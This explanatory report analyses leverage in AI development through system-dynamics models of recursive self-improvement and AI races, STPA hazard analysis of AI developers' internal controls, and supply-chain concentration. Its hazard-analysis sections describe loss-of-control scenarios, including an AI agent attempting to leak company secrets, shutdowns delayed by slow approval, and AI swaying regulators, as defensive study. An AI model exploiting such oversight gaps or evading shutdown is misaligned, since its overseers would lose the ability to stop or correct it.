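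Centrality is attractive because it needs no data or modelling skill and always produces a ranking. Crielaard and colleagues suggested several improvements. Analysts could weight each arrow by the strength or speed of its effect, with negative weights for arrows marked with a minus sign. They could use eigenvector centrality, which scores a variable more highly if its neighbours also score highly, and which correlated with causal influence in diagrams without loops. They could also use methods that select a good set of variables together instead of ranking them separately.

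Weights would help, but they remove most of the convenience. An analyst who has a signed strength for every arrow and adds up the effects along all routes is close to using the response formula, and needs a source for those strengths. Weights also can't represent an effect that depends on a third variable. In an example from Crielaard and colleagues, having fewer cars on the road leads to more cycling only if the streets are suitable for bicycles.

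They also pointed out that many of Meadows's places to intervene, such as a system's rules or goals, do not correspond to any single variable in a diagram. They mainly recommended making it easier to build a model with equations, using experts' judgement where measurements are missing.

A node's position can matter. In the 2017 test on Forrester's world model, a measure of influence identified powerful nodes, although the researchers could check this only because the model already had equations.

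### Proposals to map AI governance

Hugo Roger Paz, an Argentine researcher who studies why engineering students drop out, has proposed a similar search for levers in AI governance. In *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025), he imagines a law that imposes strict duties on AI systems that make high-risk decisions, such as whom to hire. A company responds by splitting its hiring system into a filter, a recommender and a human reviewer, each of which escapes those duties. Each part passes its audit, but the system still discriminates because of how the parts work together. Paz recommends mapping the actors, incentives and feedback loops to find "structural leverage points", then simulating a rule before adopting it. The scenario is plausible, but he offers it as an illustration and does not draw or test such a map.

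His other paper from December 2025, *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance*, proposes maps of how data move, how companies depend on one another and how rules in one field affect another. Analysts would use the maps to measure concentration, coupling and bottlenecks and to identify leverage points. Paz describes this as a template that nobody has yet implemented, and notes that the data it would need do not exist.

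He did use betweenness on a real network, the course prerequisites for engineering students at his university. The longest chain contained fourteen courses and took at least seven semesters. Betweenness suits this network much better than it suits a causal loop diagram, because every arrow has the same meaning, no chain loops back, and students must follow the arrows. A map of which companies supply which others would have some of these advantages. It would have few of them if it also included public trust, competition and regulation, and the objections of Crielaard and colleagues would then apply.

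### From arrows to equations

Instead of scoring a diagram, modellers can write an equation for each variable. They distinguish stocks, such as the number of chips a laboratory owns, from flows, such as the number it buys each month. A computer starts from today's stocks, calculates the flows, updates the stocks and repeats this for as many months as the modeller wants.

Sensitivity analysis then shows which numbers most affect the outcome. In the simplest version, the modeller changes one number by perhaps 10%, keeps the rest fixed, reruns the model and records how far the outcome moves. Repeating this for every number produces a ranking that applies only near the starting values. Because some numbers matter mainly in combination, the modeller should also change several at once, often by running the model on thousands of random combinations.

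The result still doesn't measure leverage, because it leaves out the effort needed to change each number in real life. It also can't reveal a number as a lever if the modeller never varies that number. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of two countries racing to build very advanced AI, treats the rate at which they learn to make it safe as fixed and equal for both. That version can't show what would happen if one country spent more on safety research, although the paper sketches an extension that could.

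### Forrester's city

Meadows's warning about pushing levers the wrong way came from Jay Forrester, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who founded this style of modelling. His best-known example of this mistake is from *Urban Dynamics* (1969), a simulation of a city with a fixed area of land over 250 years. The city grows, fills its land and then stagnates, with ageing buildings, too much poor-quality housing and too few jobs.

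Forrester tested several popular remedies in the model, and building low-cost housing made things worse. New homes attracted people looking for work but occupied land that businesses could have used, so more people competed for fewer jobs. He got better results by demolishing about 5% of the slum housing each year and encouraging new businesses in its place. Housing was a powerful lever in this model, but government policy at the time moved it in the wrong direction.

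Critics objected that the model had no suburbs and treated the rest of the world as an unlimited reservoir, which people left when the city was attractive and returned to when it was not. The model did not count what happened to them outside the city. For example, a city might have 100 households, 70 of which have a job. If it demolishes the homes of 20 jobless households and they move away, the employment rate rises from 70% to 87.5%, although nobody has found work. A model that included the neighbouring towns would show that the 20 households were still jobless.

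The critics also complained that Forrester had used little data. He had relied heavily on conversations with people who knew cities well, including a former mayor of Boston. Meadows later took the demolition of many American housing projects as support for Forrester's model, but cities demolished them for several reasons, including crime and poor maintenance, so this is weak evidence for the model's mechanism.

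Ordinary sensitivity analysis would not have answered the objection about neighbouring towns, because it only varies the numbers in Forrester's equations, and none of them represents those towns. Testing the objection requires a different model that includes them. Forrester's central insight may still be right, since his model city shows how a well-meant policy can strengthen the loop it is supposed to weaken. But whether more housing is the wrong direction depends on where the modeller draws the boundary and whose welfare the modeller counts.

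### When AI research would accelerate itself

Economists have applied this method to a feedback loop within AI. Better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems help researchers find better algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines how strong this loop would have to be for progress to keep accelerating without more researchers or chips.

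Their diagrams resemble causal loop diagrams with a number on each arrow. The number is an elasticity, the percentage change in one variable caused by a 1% change in another. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it. Researchers also build on earlier discoveries, which can make new ones easier or harder to find, so the model includes a direct effect of existing algorithms on further improvement. Progress accelerates by itself if

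direct effect + (effect of algorithms on capability × effect of capability on further improvement) > 1

For most established industries, economists have found a direct effect well below 1, because new ideas become harder to find. AI research would therefore need a strong contribution from the loop through capability.

To use the available data, Cunningham and colleagues rearranged this into a product of three factors:

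return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

The return to research is how fast algorithms improve compared with how fast research effort grows. The paper estimates that both roughly triple each year, which gives a return of about 1. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests, and uses an earlier estimate that a 1% improvement in algorithms raises a model's score by about 0.065 points. The loop can then sustain itself if each extra point makes AI research at least 15% more productive. At that rate, a 1% improvement in algorithms raises research productivity by 0.065 × 15%, or about 1%, which is enough to produce another 1% improvement when the return is 1.

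Their rough estimate of the actual figure since coding agents appeared was 9% per point. At that rate, a 1% improvement leads to a further improvement of only about 0.59%, so the loop is too weak to sustain acceleration, but it can still amplify a lasting change in research effort. Under these assumptions, a 1% increase in effort would eventually improve algorithms by 1 ÷ (1 − 0.59) ≈ 2.4%, and a cut would be amplified to the same extent.

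Raising all three factors by 30% increases the loop's strength from 0.59 to 1.29, above the threshold of 1, while raising any one of them by 30% increases it only to 0.76. Someone who tested the factors only separately could conclude that the threshold was out of reach.

The conclusion also depends on the estimate of how fast algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues collected several published estimates, and the table shows how the threshold changes when each one replaces the figure in the main calculation and everything else stays the same.

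| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Return to research | Productivity gain per point needed for self-sustaining acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times (main calculation) | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.10 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, the threshold falls below 9%, and self-sustaining acceleration would already have begun. But if research effort is growing faster than the calculation assumes, the return to research is lower and the threshold higher. That is possible, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues called their calibration very rough, thought the loop was getting stronger, and did not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

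Because the three factors multiply, a 20% reduction in any of them weakens the loop by 20%. In this model, someone who wants to slow the loop has no reason to prefer one factor until they know how much effort each reduction would take. Bottlenecks could change this. Suppose training an AI model requires two processes, each using half of the compute, and AI can improve only one. Even if that process came to need no compute, overall efficiency would only double. Progress would come in a spurt and then depend on the other process, which would become the better target for anyone trying to speed up or slow down progress.

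The loop could also speed up AI research without doing much for the rest of the economy, if AI improves at optimising algorithms but not at most other work. But revenue from better models pays for more compute and data, as in the investment loop above. Adding the investment loop to a model requires five more elasticities, some of which have hardly been measured.

### Laboratories that learn from one another

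Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, studied the same feedback with a model that can include several competing developers. His main measure resembles the reproduction number of an infection:

R = χa ÷ σ

Here a is how strongly an improvement in AI could raise the productivity of later research, χ is the fraction of that gain left after testing, approval and deployment, and σ is how much harder further progress becomes. In one scenario, a starts at 3, χ at 0.5 and σ at 2, so R is 0.75 and each improvement leads to a smaller one. As AI becomes more capable, χ rises and R climbs slightly above 1. Later σ grows, R falls again, and the self-amplifying phase ends.

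Burtsev varied the feedback strength, *a*, while keeping the other numbers fixed. Without feedback, his model takes 24 years to reach a level he labels artificial general intelligence and another 72 years to reach superintelligence. With *a* equal to 15, the first stage takes 4.5 years and the second less than six months. Stronger feedback shortens the first stage about fivefold and the second about 160-fold, so a lever on feedback could look modest or enormous depending on which stage an analyst measures. Burtsev chose both levels for illustration, set the 24 years to match expert surveys, and did not estimate *a* from data. He also varied two numbers together and found that the same value of *a* can produce a self-amplifying phase or none, depending on how quickly research becomes harder.

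In this model, more money, staff or compute speeds up progress without changing R, because it accelerates the gains and the rise in difficulty equally. If that is right, limiting compute would delay a self-amplifying phase but not prevent it, while a slower or stricter approval process could prevent it by lowering χ. But this result follows from how Burtsev wrote the equations, and he acknowledges that more compute might also strengthen the feedback or shorten the development cycle.

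With several developers, improvements at one can raise productivity at another. In an example with two identical laboratories, each improvement leads to 0.7 more improvements in the same laboratory and 0.4 in the other. Neither laboratory can sustain acceleration alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1. If secrecy or security reduced the transfer from 0.4 to 0.2, the reproduction number would fall to 0.9. The most effective lever in this example is the link between the laboratories, which an analyst who studied each one separately would miss.

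Burtsev compared three such networks. Secretive laboratories with strong internal feedback took about 10.4 years to reach general intelligence and 6.1 more to reach superintelligence. An open ecosystem, with 20% less research effort but more sharing, took 9.8 and 2.8 years. Competing blocs of countries, with 20% more effort than the laboratories, took 9.0 and 4.4 years. The comparison does not isolate the effect of openness on the second stage, because the networks also differ in effort, internal feedback and the length of the development cycle.

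Most models of AI races centre on a choice between speed and safety, which these networks don't include. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises several such models. In a 2016 model by Armstrong and colleagues, a large prize for arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe. In a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh, two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. They race indefinitely if the risk is low but not if it is high, and holding back is harder if they can hide their capabilities.

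Experiments with people can test some of these assumptions. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. The planned comparison between risk levels did not support the expected effect, but falling behind pushed players towards unsafe choices. According to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a later study in which language models played a similar game, the risk in the original game was private, so the result does not refute Fudenberg and Koh, in whose model all firms share one disaster. But it suggests that modellers should not assume people will slow down when the danger increases.

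Burtsev's model and Fudenberg and Koh's have opposite implications for secrecy. If laboratories share less, improvements spread less and the joint feedback weakens, which should slow progress. But if each laboratory also knows less about its rivals, an agreement to go slowly becomes harder to sustain. A government that encouraged secrecy could therefore push a powerful lever in the right or the wrong direction, as in Forrester's city. The models show that the outcome depends on how much laboratories learn from one another's work and how they react to news of a rival's progress. Varying the numbers in either model cannot show which effect is larger in reality, because that depends on facts about laboratories that the modellers had to assume.

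## Hazard analysis of AI developers as control systems

Models of AI races must include an assumption about how a laboratory reacts to what it learns. Safety engineers study such reactions by mapping who can give orders to whom, what information comes back, and how long each takes. They then look for ways the arrangement could cause an accident even if everyone did their job.

### Accidents in which nothing broke

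NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander in 1999, most likely because software switched off the engines 40 metres above the surface. Sensors in the legs were supposed to detect touchdown, but they also gave a false signal when the legs unfolded, and the software treated it as a landing. The sensors, legs and software had all worked as designed. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains that the false signal was normal but that the software's requirements did not mention it.

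Their other examples include a problem on a ferry service in Washington state. A local rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. Cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so the device disabled them on board, and they blocked the ferries until tow trucks arrived.

An engineer who tests each part separately can easily miss accidents like these. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, therefore treats safety as a problem of control. A controller is a person, organisation or program that keeps a process within safe limits, such as a maximum pressure in a chemical reactor. It acts on the process through control actions and receives information about it through feedback. It chooses its actions using a *process model*, its estimate of the process's current state. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*,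 traces the command that destroyed the lander to a false process model, in which the spacecraft was already on the ground.

Leveson's theory, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), defines risk by how well the controls can enforce the safe limits, not by the probability that something will fail. A plant that has never had an accident could therefore still be dangerous if nobody there could stop one.

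The controllers are often managers. Before the 2005 explosion at the Texas City oil refinery, managers had feedback from company audits that identified serious risks, but did not act on it. They also weakened the refinery's feedback by discouraging staff from reporting safety problems upwards.

Leveson distinguishes three levels of causes, from lowest to highest: events, such as an explosion; the conditions that directly produce events, such as a badly designed valve; and systemic factors, such as pressure to keep production going. She expects work on systemic factors to improve safety most broadly, because the same factors contribute to many different accidents. Like Meadows's ranking, this claim leaves out how hard it would be to make a change, such as relieving the pressure on production.

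### One decision in four steps

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) turns this theory into a procedure. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) applies it to an AI company that uses its own models to write code. The example below takes its loss and hazard from that paper but simplifies the rest to a single decision about whether the company's leaders should let employees use a new model internally.

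The analyst begins with losses, outcomes that the people responsible for the system consider unacceptable. Carlucci and colleagues list six for an AI developer, including loss of revenue, loss of trade secrets and loss of human control over the company's code and infrastructure. A hazard is a state of the system that would lead to a loss if outside conditions were bad enough. Carlucci and colleagues identify eight, one of which is that the safeguards do not match the model's real abilities or autonomy. Reversing this hazard gives a safety constraint: the safeguards must always be strong enough for the model in use. A backup constraint requires the company to notice any mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model.

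The next step is to draw the control structure. Here the leaders are the controller, and the model's use inside the company is the controlled process. The leaders can authorise, restrict or pause that use. They get information from test results, incident reports and employees who raise concerns. Their beliefs about the model's abilities and the strength of the safeguards make up their process model.

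The analyst then goes through each control action and considers four ways in which it could be unsafe.

| How the action could be unsafe | Authorising the model | Pausing the model |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders do not take it | Staff lack a tool they need to repair a serious security flaw | The model keeps running although its safeguards are too weak |
| Leaders take it in the wrong circumstances | The model's abilities exceed the safeguards | Other safety systems stop working because they depend on the model |
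| Leaders take it too early, too late or out of order | Employees start using the model before testers have finished | Faulty code has already reached other systems |
| The action lasts too long or ends too soon | A temporary permission continues after the reason for it has gone | Use resumes before anyone has fixed the problem |

The table lists pausing as both a remedy and a possible hazard. An analyst who assumed that more restriction is always safer would miss the hazard.

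The last step is to find loss scenarios, the reasons an unsafe action might happen. Suppose leaders pause the model too late. They may have had accurate information but hesitated because a rival was ahead. They may have decided quickly, but only after the report had waited in a queue for a week. They may have ordered the pause in time, but another team delayed passing the order on. Or the team may have stopped the model promptly, but automated systems had already spread its faulty code.

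Each scenario calls for a different remedy. Leaders who hesitate need a firmer rule about when to pause, and a slow report needs a faster route. A direct line to the operators would prevent the delay in passing on the order. A waiting period before new code spreads would allow time for a prompt pause to work.

### What the public record leaves unassigned

Carlucci and colleagues focused on internal use because an AI agent that can change a developer's code might also affect the systems that train, test and oversee it. They define loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably limit, check, reverse or stop such changes in time to prevent serious harm. They reconstructed a generic developer from companies' safety frameworks, reports on particular models, research on controlling AI, and Californian and European law.

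Besides STPA, the researchers used STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis), which examines the plan for a system before it is built. The analyst records who controls what, by which actions and with what feedback, and treats anything the plan leaves out as a finding. AI companies do not publish such plans, so the researchers compiled one from the documents. They then compared the requirements it implied with other research, press investigations and whistleblowers' accounts, and marked each requirement as met, violated or unknown.

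The resulting model has 15 controllers and 21 rows, each describing one control relationship. Carlucci and colleagues found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies in it. The documents were fairly detailed about everyday checks, such as access controls and code review, but much less so about who sets the policies behind those checks. Four control actions had no named executor:

- Maintaining the rules on which sensitive resources a model may use.
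- Assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and producing quarterly summaries of it.
- Pausing, restricting or rerouting a model's use if confidence in it falls far enough.
- Reporting safety incidents to the regulator.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, requires two of these, the quarterly summaries and the incident reports. Incident reports are due within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent. Someone outside the company could not tell from these documents which official was responsible for the summaries and reports.

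The documents do name an executive safety officer who can authorise temporary internal use of a model before a full audit is complete. Carlucci and colleagues found no named counterpart with the power to contract deployment, although in their table the safety officer can also "authorise or restrict" its scope in general. Nobody is named as having the power to pull back a model that is already in use. The table also lists no feedback channel for that power or for either of the officer's decisions. In the leadership example above, outsiders could see that the company has a brake, but not who may use it or what information would prompt them to.

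The company may well have someone doing each of these jobs. Carlucci and colleagues say that their findings concern the published structure, not what happens inside any laboratory. The gaps are therefore better evidence of what regulators and the public cannot check than of what companies fail to do.

### Delay and drift

For the STPA, Carlucci and colleagues drew a simpler structure with three controllers: a safety oversight team, a software engineer and the AI agent. They listed 22 ways these controllers' actions could be unsafe. They generated about 250 loss scenarios with the help of a language model, checked them, and condensed them into 35 general ones with the help of a second model. In the case they examine most closely, the oversight team shuts down an agent only after it has done harm. The team may have recognised the danger but had to wait for approval through a slow procedure,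 or the warning may have reached it late. In other scenarios, which are familiar from ordinary offices, each controller assumes that another is dealing with the problem, or people stop responding to a kind of warning that has often turned out to be harmless.

Their third method, FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method), concerns how small, normal variations in people's work can combine into something dangerous. They divided the company's use of the agent into six activities. Setting policies and permissions affects four of the others: how developers use the agent, what the agent may do, how its code enters the company's systems, and how staff monitor it. Over several months, managers might grant exceptions, retire alerts that had never caught anything, and leave review rules unchanged as the amount of AI-written code grew. Each decision could be reasonable, but the same pressure for productivity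 would loosen all the safeguards together.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that four safeguards each miss 10% of problems, independently of one another. One problem in 10,000 then gets past all four. If one safeguard weakens until it misses 20%, two in 10,000 get through. If a lax policy weakens all four by that amount, 16 in 10,000 get through. Although it inspects no code, the office that sets the policy could therefore be a high-leverage node.

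Replacing the model can open a similar gap much faster. The new model may be more capable from its first day, while the safeguards are still the ones chosen for the old model. A company that watched only for gradual decline would not expect this.

FRAM relies on observing how people really work, but Carlucci and colleagues had only descriptions of how people are supposed to work. They have not shown that drift is happening at any laboratory. The method also assumes that everyone is trying to do the job properly, so it is poorly suited to analysing an AI system that deliberately works against its overseers.

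### When someone has the authority but does not use it

Naming a person who can pause a model would fill one gap in the public record but might not lead to a pause. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies the method to a published sketch of how a company might argue that its internal AI agent is safe. In one of the paper's loss scenarios, the responsible team detects an attempt to leak company secrets but delays the shutdown so that important research can finish, believing that closer monitoring will be enough. Security staff disagree but lack the authority to overrule the heads of research. The leak succeeds, and everyone learns that business priorities can override the shutdown rule.

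The technology in this scenario detects the leak, so improving detection would do little to help. The hazard comes from the low rank of the people who want to stop and from competition, much as in Critch's story of boards that cancel their meetings. Mylius does not claim that only STPA could have found this scenario, and the sketch he examined was not meant to be exhaustive.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general list of ways a human controller could fail to restrain an AI system. Regulators may not have set any limits, because the technology has outpaced them or because governments disagree about acceptable risk. The system may act too fast for controllers to respond. Controllers may also know they should switch a system off but be unwilling to, because their revenue, essential services or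 personal reputations now depend on it.

Another danger on the list is that governments or companies relax a safeguard because no accident has happened. Suppose that an AI system without the safeguard would have a 10% chance of a serious accident each year. The chance of three years without one would still be

0.9³ ≈ 73%

so three quiet years reveal very little about whether the safeguard was needed. Barrett and colleagues recommend regular audits and formal reviews of changes, which can detect weakening controls before an accident does.

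The list is meant to help an analyst think about a specific system, and they tried it on an invented case, an intelligence agency that uses AI to look for bomb threats in chat messages. They studied only a simple loop in which people control a system that contains AI. They considered company hierarchies and regulators only through the limits these set, and they did not cover competing AI agents. They warned that no method of hazard analysis is guaranteed to find every hazard.

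### Up the chain of control

Some AI safety researchers who use these ideas advise analysts to trace the chain of control upward from a company's leaders to its board, its regulators and beyond. At each level, the analyst considers what the controller can observe, how well it understands what it observes, how it decides and what it can do. A regulator might have the legal power to suspend a model but too few specialists to judge the company's evidence, or industry lobbying might influence its decision. More legal power would not solve either problem.

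A gap at one level may also be caused by something at a higher level. If no one in a company has clear authority to pause a model, the board may never have assigned it, perhaps because no law required it to. A legal requirement could then close the same gap at many companies, although it would probably take longer than a decision by one board.

This hierarchy is less dependable for AI than for a chemical plant, because AI can influence every level above it. AI-generated propaganda could sway voters, and AI-assisted lobbying could weaken regulation or affect court cases. Automating research would leave a company with fewer employees who might notice wrongdoing and report it, even if the AI system did exactly what its owners wanted.

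Most control diagrams show orders going down and information coming up. When influence also travels up, it creates new feedback loops and makes the levels less independent. An analyst who counted the board, the regulator and the courts as three separate safeguards would overestimate their protection if the same AI system could influence all three. A higher node has authority over more of the system, but focusing all effort there is not necessarily safer. People could also use AI to strengthen these levels, for example to help a regulator analyse a company's evidence.

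### From a gap to a lever

A control diagram is a more specific guide to intervention than centrality scores calculated from causal loop diagrams. Its main arrows represent orders or feedback, and the analyst has to explain how changing one of them would prevent a loss. Someone can appoint a controller where one is missing, require a report where feedback is missing, and, where feedback comes too late, shorten its route or let people act without waiting for it.

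But we can find a gap without knowing how much leverage it has. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a warning takes three days to reach the leaders, the leaders take four days to meet, and stopping the model takes one more day. The total is eight days, but the harm becomes irreversible after five. The table shows the effect of several reforms.

| Reform | Days until the model stops | In time? |
|---|---|---|
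| None | 8 | No |
| Halve the reporting time | 6.5 | No |
| Halve the wait for a meeting | 6 | No |
| Halve both | 4.5 | Yes |
| Let a duty officer pause the model without a meeting | 4 | Yes |

An STPA would identify the slow report and the slow meeting as hazards, but it wouldn't show that the duty officer is the only reform here that works on its own. That result depends on how long the harm takes, since none of the reforms would be necessary if it took ten days and none would be enough if it took two. The choice between reforms also depends on the expense and other drawbacks of each, including false alarms that stop useful work.

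Carlucci and colleagues chose not to rank their findings. They argued that estimating likelihood and severity would require records that companies do not publish, and that numbers derived from public documents would look more reliable than they were. The number of gaps does not measure danger either. Many of the gaps they found in the well-documented checks concerned whether those checks were fast or thorough enough, and nobody could raise that question about a check that a company had never described. A company that published more might therefore appear to have more gaps.

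The findings also depend on who does the analysis. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledged that other analysts could draw different boundaries, choose different controllers and find different hazards in the same documents. They regarded this as normal for qualitative methods, which at least make each judgement visible and open to challenge. They did not have a second team repeat the work, so it is unclear which findings another team would reproduce. They also used language models to suggest scenarios, which may have influenced what they considered.

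Evidence from other industries is encouraging but not conclusive. Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison, STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found and many more, at lower cost. However, they developed and teach the method, and finding more scenarios may not prevent more accidents. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers spent five months, part-time, looking for weaknesses in a service. They found defects, and finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That is a good result for little effort, but the judgement was made in hindsight and concerns reliability, not loss of control over AI.

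Better measurements would have to come from the developers. Carlucci and colleagues propose that companies regularly record how long they take to act on an alert, how much AI-written code each reviewer has to cover, and how many exceptions to the rules are in force and how old they are. Companies would publish summaries and give the details to an auditor in confidence, since some details could help an attacker. If a company kept such records before and after it gave a named officer the power to pause a model, it could begin to estimate the leverage of that change.

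## Measured maps of the AI ecosystem, and what outages reveal

Outsiders can see much of what people and companies in the AI ecosystem buy, sell and copy, though not how long an AI company takes to act on an alert. Market analysts publish each supplier's share of sales, researchers estimate who owns the world's AI chips, and people who upload a model often record which model they started from. These measurements show where the ecosystem is concentrated, but they are less informative about leverage, which also depends on how quickly others could replace a node.

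### Market shares and the Herfindahl index

A firm's market share is its fraction of total sales. On its own it reveals little about the rest of the market, since a firm with 40% could have one large rival or sixty small ones. Economists therefore often use the Herfindahl index (in full, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index), which squares every firm's share and adds up the results:

Herfindahl index = 10,000 × Σ (share)²

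The index reaches its maximum of 10,000 when one firm has the whole market. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same value.

Foundries, which make chips that other companies have designed, are a good example. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) gives TSMC of Taiwan 72.5% of sales in the second quarter of 2026, followed by Samsung with 5.9%, SMIC with 5.4%, UMC with 3.9% and GlobalFoundries with 3.2%. Squaring the percentages directly gives

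72.5² + 5.9² + 5.4² + 3.9² + 3.2² ≈ 5,346

The smaller foundries would add about ten points to the index. The market is therefore as concentrated as one with 1.9 equal-sized firms, and TSMC accounts for nearly all of the index. US competition authorities consider a market highly concentrated when the index exceeds 1,800.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compiled shares and indices for many layers of the AI supply chain. The table combines them with the foundry calculation. The index for accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run AI models, is the lowest value consistent with the leading firm's share.

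| Layer | Leading share | Herfindahl index | Date of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium, a metal used in chips | China, 99% | 9,804 | 2025 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | ASML, 100% | 10,000 | 2025 |
| Advanced packaging, which joins processors to memory | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 | 2025 |
| AI accelerators | Nvidia, 86% | at least 7,396 | 2025 |
| Foundries | TSMC, 72.5% | 5,346 | Mid-2026 |
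| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, 57% | 4,174 | 2025 |
| Cloud computing | Top three firms, 63% | 1,410 | 2025 |
| Use of frontier models | Top firm, 19% | 1,150 | July 2026 |

Akimitsu concludes that public debate about competition in AI focuses on the least concentrated layer, the models. The gap between the two ends of the table is too large to be measurement error, but some figures are rough. The foundry figure includes chips for phones and cars. The model figure comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, so its customers probably switch models more readily than most.

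The result for models also depends on what counts as a node. Counting each organisation that produces frontier models separately gives an index of about 500. Grouping them by country gives 5,539 for the first seven months of 2026, because nearly all of them are American or Chinese. From the same data, a competition authority could reasonably conclude that the market is contested, and a diplomat that two countries dominate it.

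Several layers are becoming more concentrated. TSMC's share of foundry sales rose from 64.4% in 2024 to 69.9% in 2025, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC rides AI wave to net nearly 70% of global foundry market* (2026). Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

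The market for high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor, has instead become less concentrated. The index in the table is consistent with the shares Lapedus reported for the third quarter of 2025 in *SK Hynix' Lead Shrinks In DRAM, HBM*: 57% for SK Hynix, 22% for Samsung and 21% for Micron. SamMobile (2026) put them at 50%, 33% and 18% in the second quarter of 2026, which gives an index of about 3,900. The index fell only slightly, even though Samsung had more than doubled its share in a year.

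### How long a substitute takes

Substitution time is how long a node's customers would need to get the same thing elsewhere. If a supplier stops, the market loses roughly

lost supply = market share × (substitution time − time that stocks last)

Ranking suppliers by market share alone can misidentify the chokepoint, because it ignores how long customers need to switch. Suppose one supplier has 90% of its market, but its customers can switch within a day. Another has 10% of a different market, and its customers need three years to find a replacement. If neither market has any inventory, a shutdown of the first supplier removes 0.9 days' worth of its market's normal supply, while a shutdown of the second removes about 110 days' worth.

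The same reasoning applies to levers. A government that persuaded the large supplier to refuse a reckless developer would delay that developer by a day, but persuading the small supplier could delay a developer that depended on it by three years.

Akimitsu argued, without measuring substitution times, that each layer in his analysis is a single production step with few or no ready substitutes, so a high index reflects a real bottleneck. This is convincing for ASML, because no other company makes such machines. But chip makers would keep the machines they already own, so a halt in deliveries would limit new factories long before it stopped production at existing ones. He also cites a 2016 study by Barrot and Sauvagnat, which found that when natural disasters struck suppliers, their customers suffered large losses mainly if the supplies were specialised and hard to replace. This supports giving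 substitution more weight than size.

The memory chip market shows that the time needed to replace a supplier depends on how many customers are looking at once. Samsung gained 12 percentage points of the market in a single quarter, so one buyer who loses a supplier may find another fairly soon, but the whole industry could not switch at once. IT之家's *Counterpoint：三季度全球 DRAM 营收逼近 2000 亿美元* (2026), a report in the Chinese technology press, says the research firm Counterpoint expects that the main new memory factories will not start production until 2028. If SK Hynix stopped production, its customers would compete for output that its rivals had mostly sold already.

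A substitute may also depend on the same upstream node as the supplier it replaces. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* attributes to Google about a quarter of all AI computing power sold since 2022. Google gets around three-quarters of its total from chips it designed itself, while the other large cloud companies rely mainly on Nvidia. Google could therefore survive the loss of Nvidia much better than Microsoft, but its own chips, like Nvidia's, need high-bandwidth memory and an advanced foundry.

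Price is a poor guide to such dependence. A rise in an input's price raises the cost of the finished product only in proportion to the input's share of that cost. If gallium made up 0.1% of a chip's cost, tripling its price would make the chip only 0.2% more expensive, but without gallium the manufacturer could not make the chip at all. China dominates gallium production because it built the refineries. Gallium is a by-product of aluminium ores, which are common, so the substitution time is mostly the time it takes to build refining capacity elsewhere.

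AI laboratories have a similar problem. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and many others depend almost entirely on the largest cloud companies for computing power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world has the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips, most of which the leading laboratories do not use and could in principle move to. But others are using much of that capacity, so a laboratory that needed a large block of chips at short notice would have to outbid them.

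### Counting connections instead of sales

Cen and colleagues instead counted the relationships that organisations announce or journalists report. They searched the web month by month for news about 36 model providers, then used a language model to extract relationships from more than 13,000 documents. After filtering, the map contained 4,520 organisations. They checked 50 entries by hand and fully confirmed 45. They could not check the sources of four others, and one had the wrong status.

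Which organisation ranks first depends on the measure. Google has the most connections and the highest betweenness. OpenAI leads on PageRank, which gives more weight to links from organisations that are themselves well connected. Nvidia supplies the most organisations, counting those it supplies directly or through one intermediary. TSMC ranks furthest upstream.

Neither TSMC nor ASML is among the 15 organisations with the most connections, although a long halt at either would damage AI development more than losing most of those 15. ASML sells a few machines to a few customers, and a count of relationships does not measure whether any one relationship is irreplaceable. The search also began from model providers, so the map covers them best. Cen and colleagues infer that the network is sensitive to the failure of its best-connected members, which is plausible if those members are hard to replace.

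### Model family trees

Models depend on one another too. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Someone who uploads a modified model can add a tag that names the original. The modification may be fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular purpose, or quantisation, which stores the model's numbers less precisely so that it runs on cheaper machines. The researchers used these tags to link each original model, the parent, to its modified versions, the children. A model's descendants are its children, their children, and so on.

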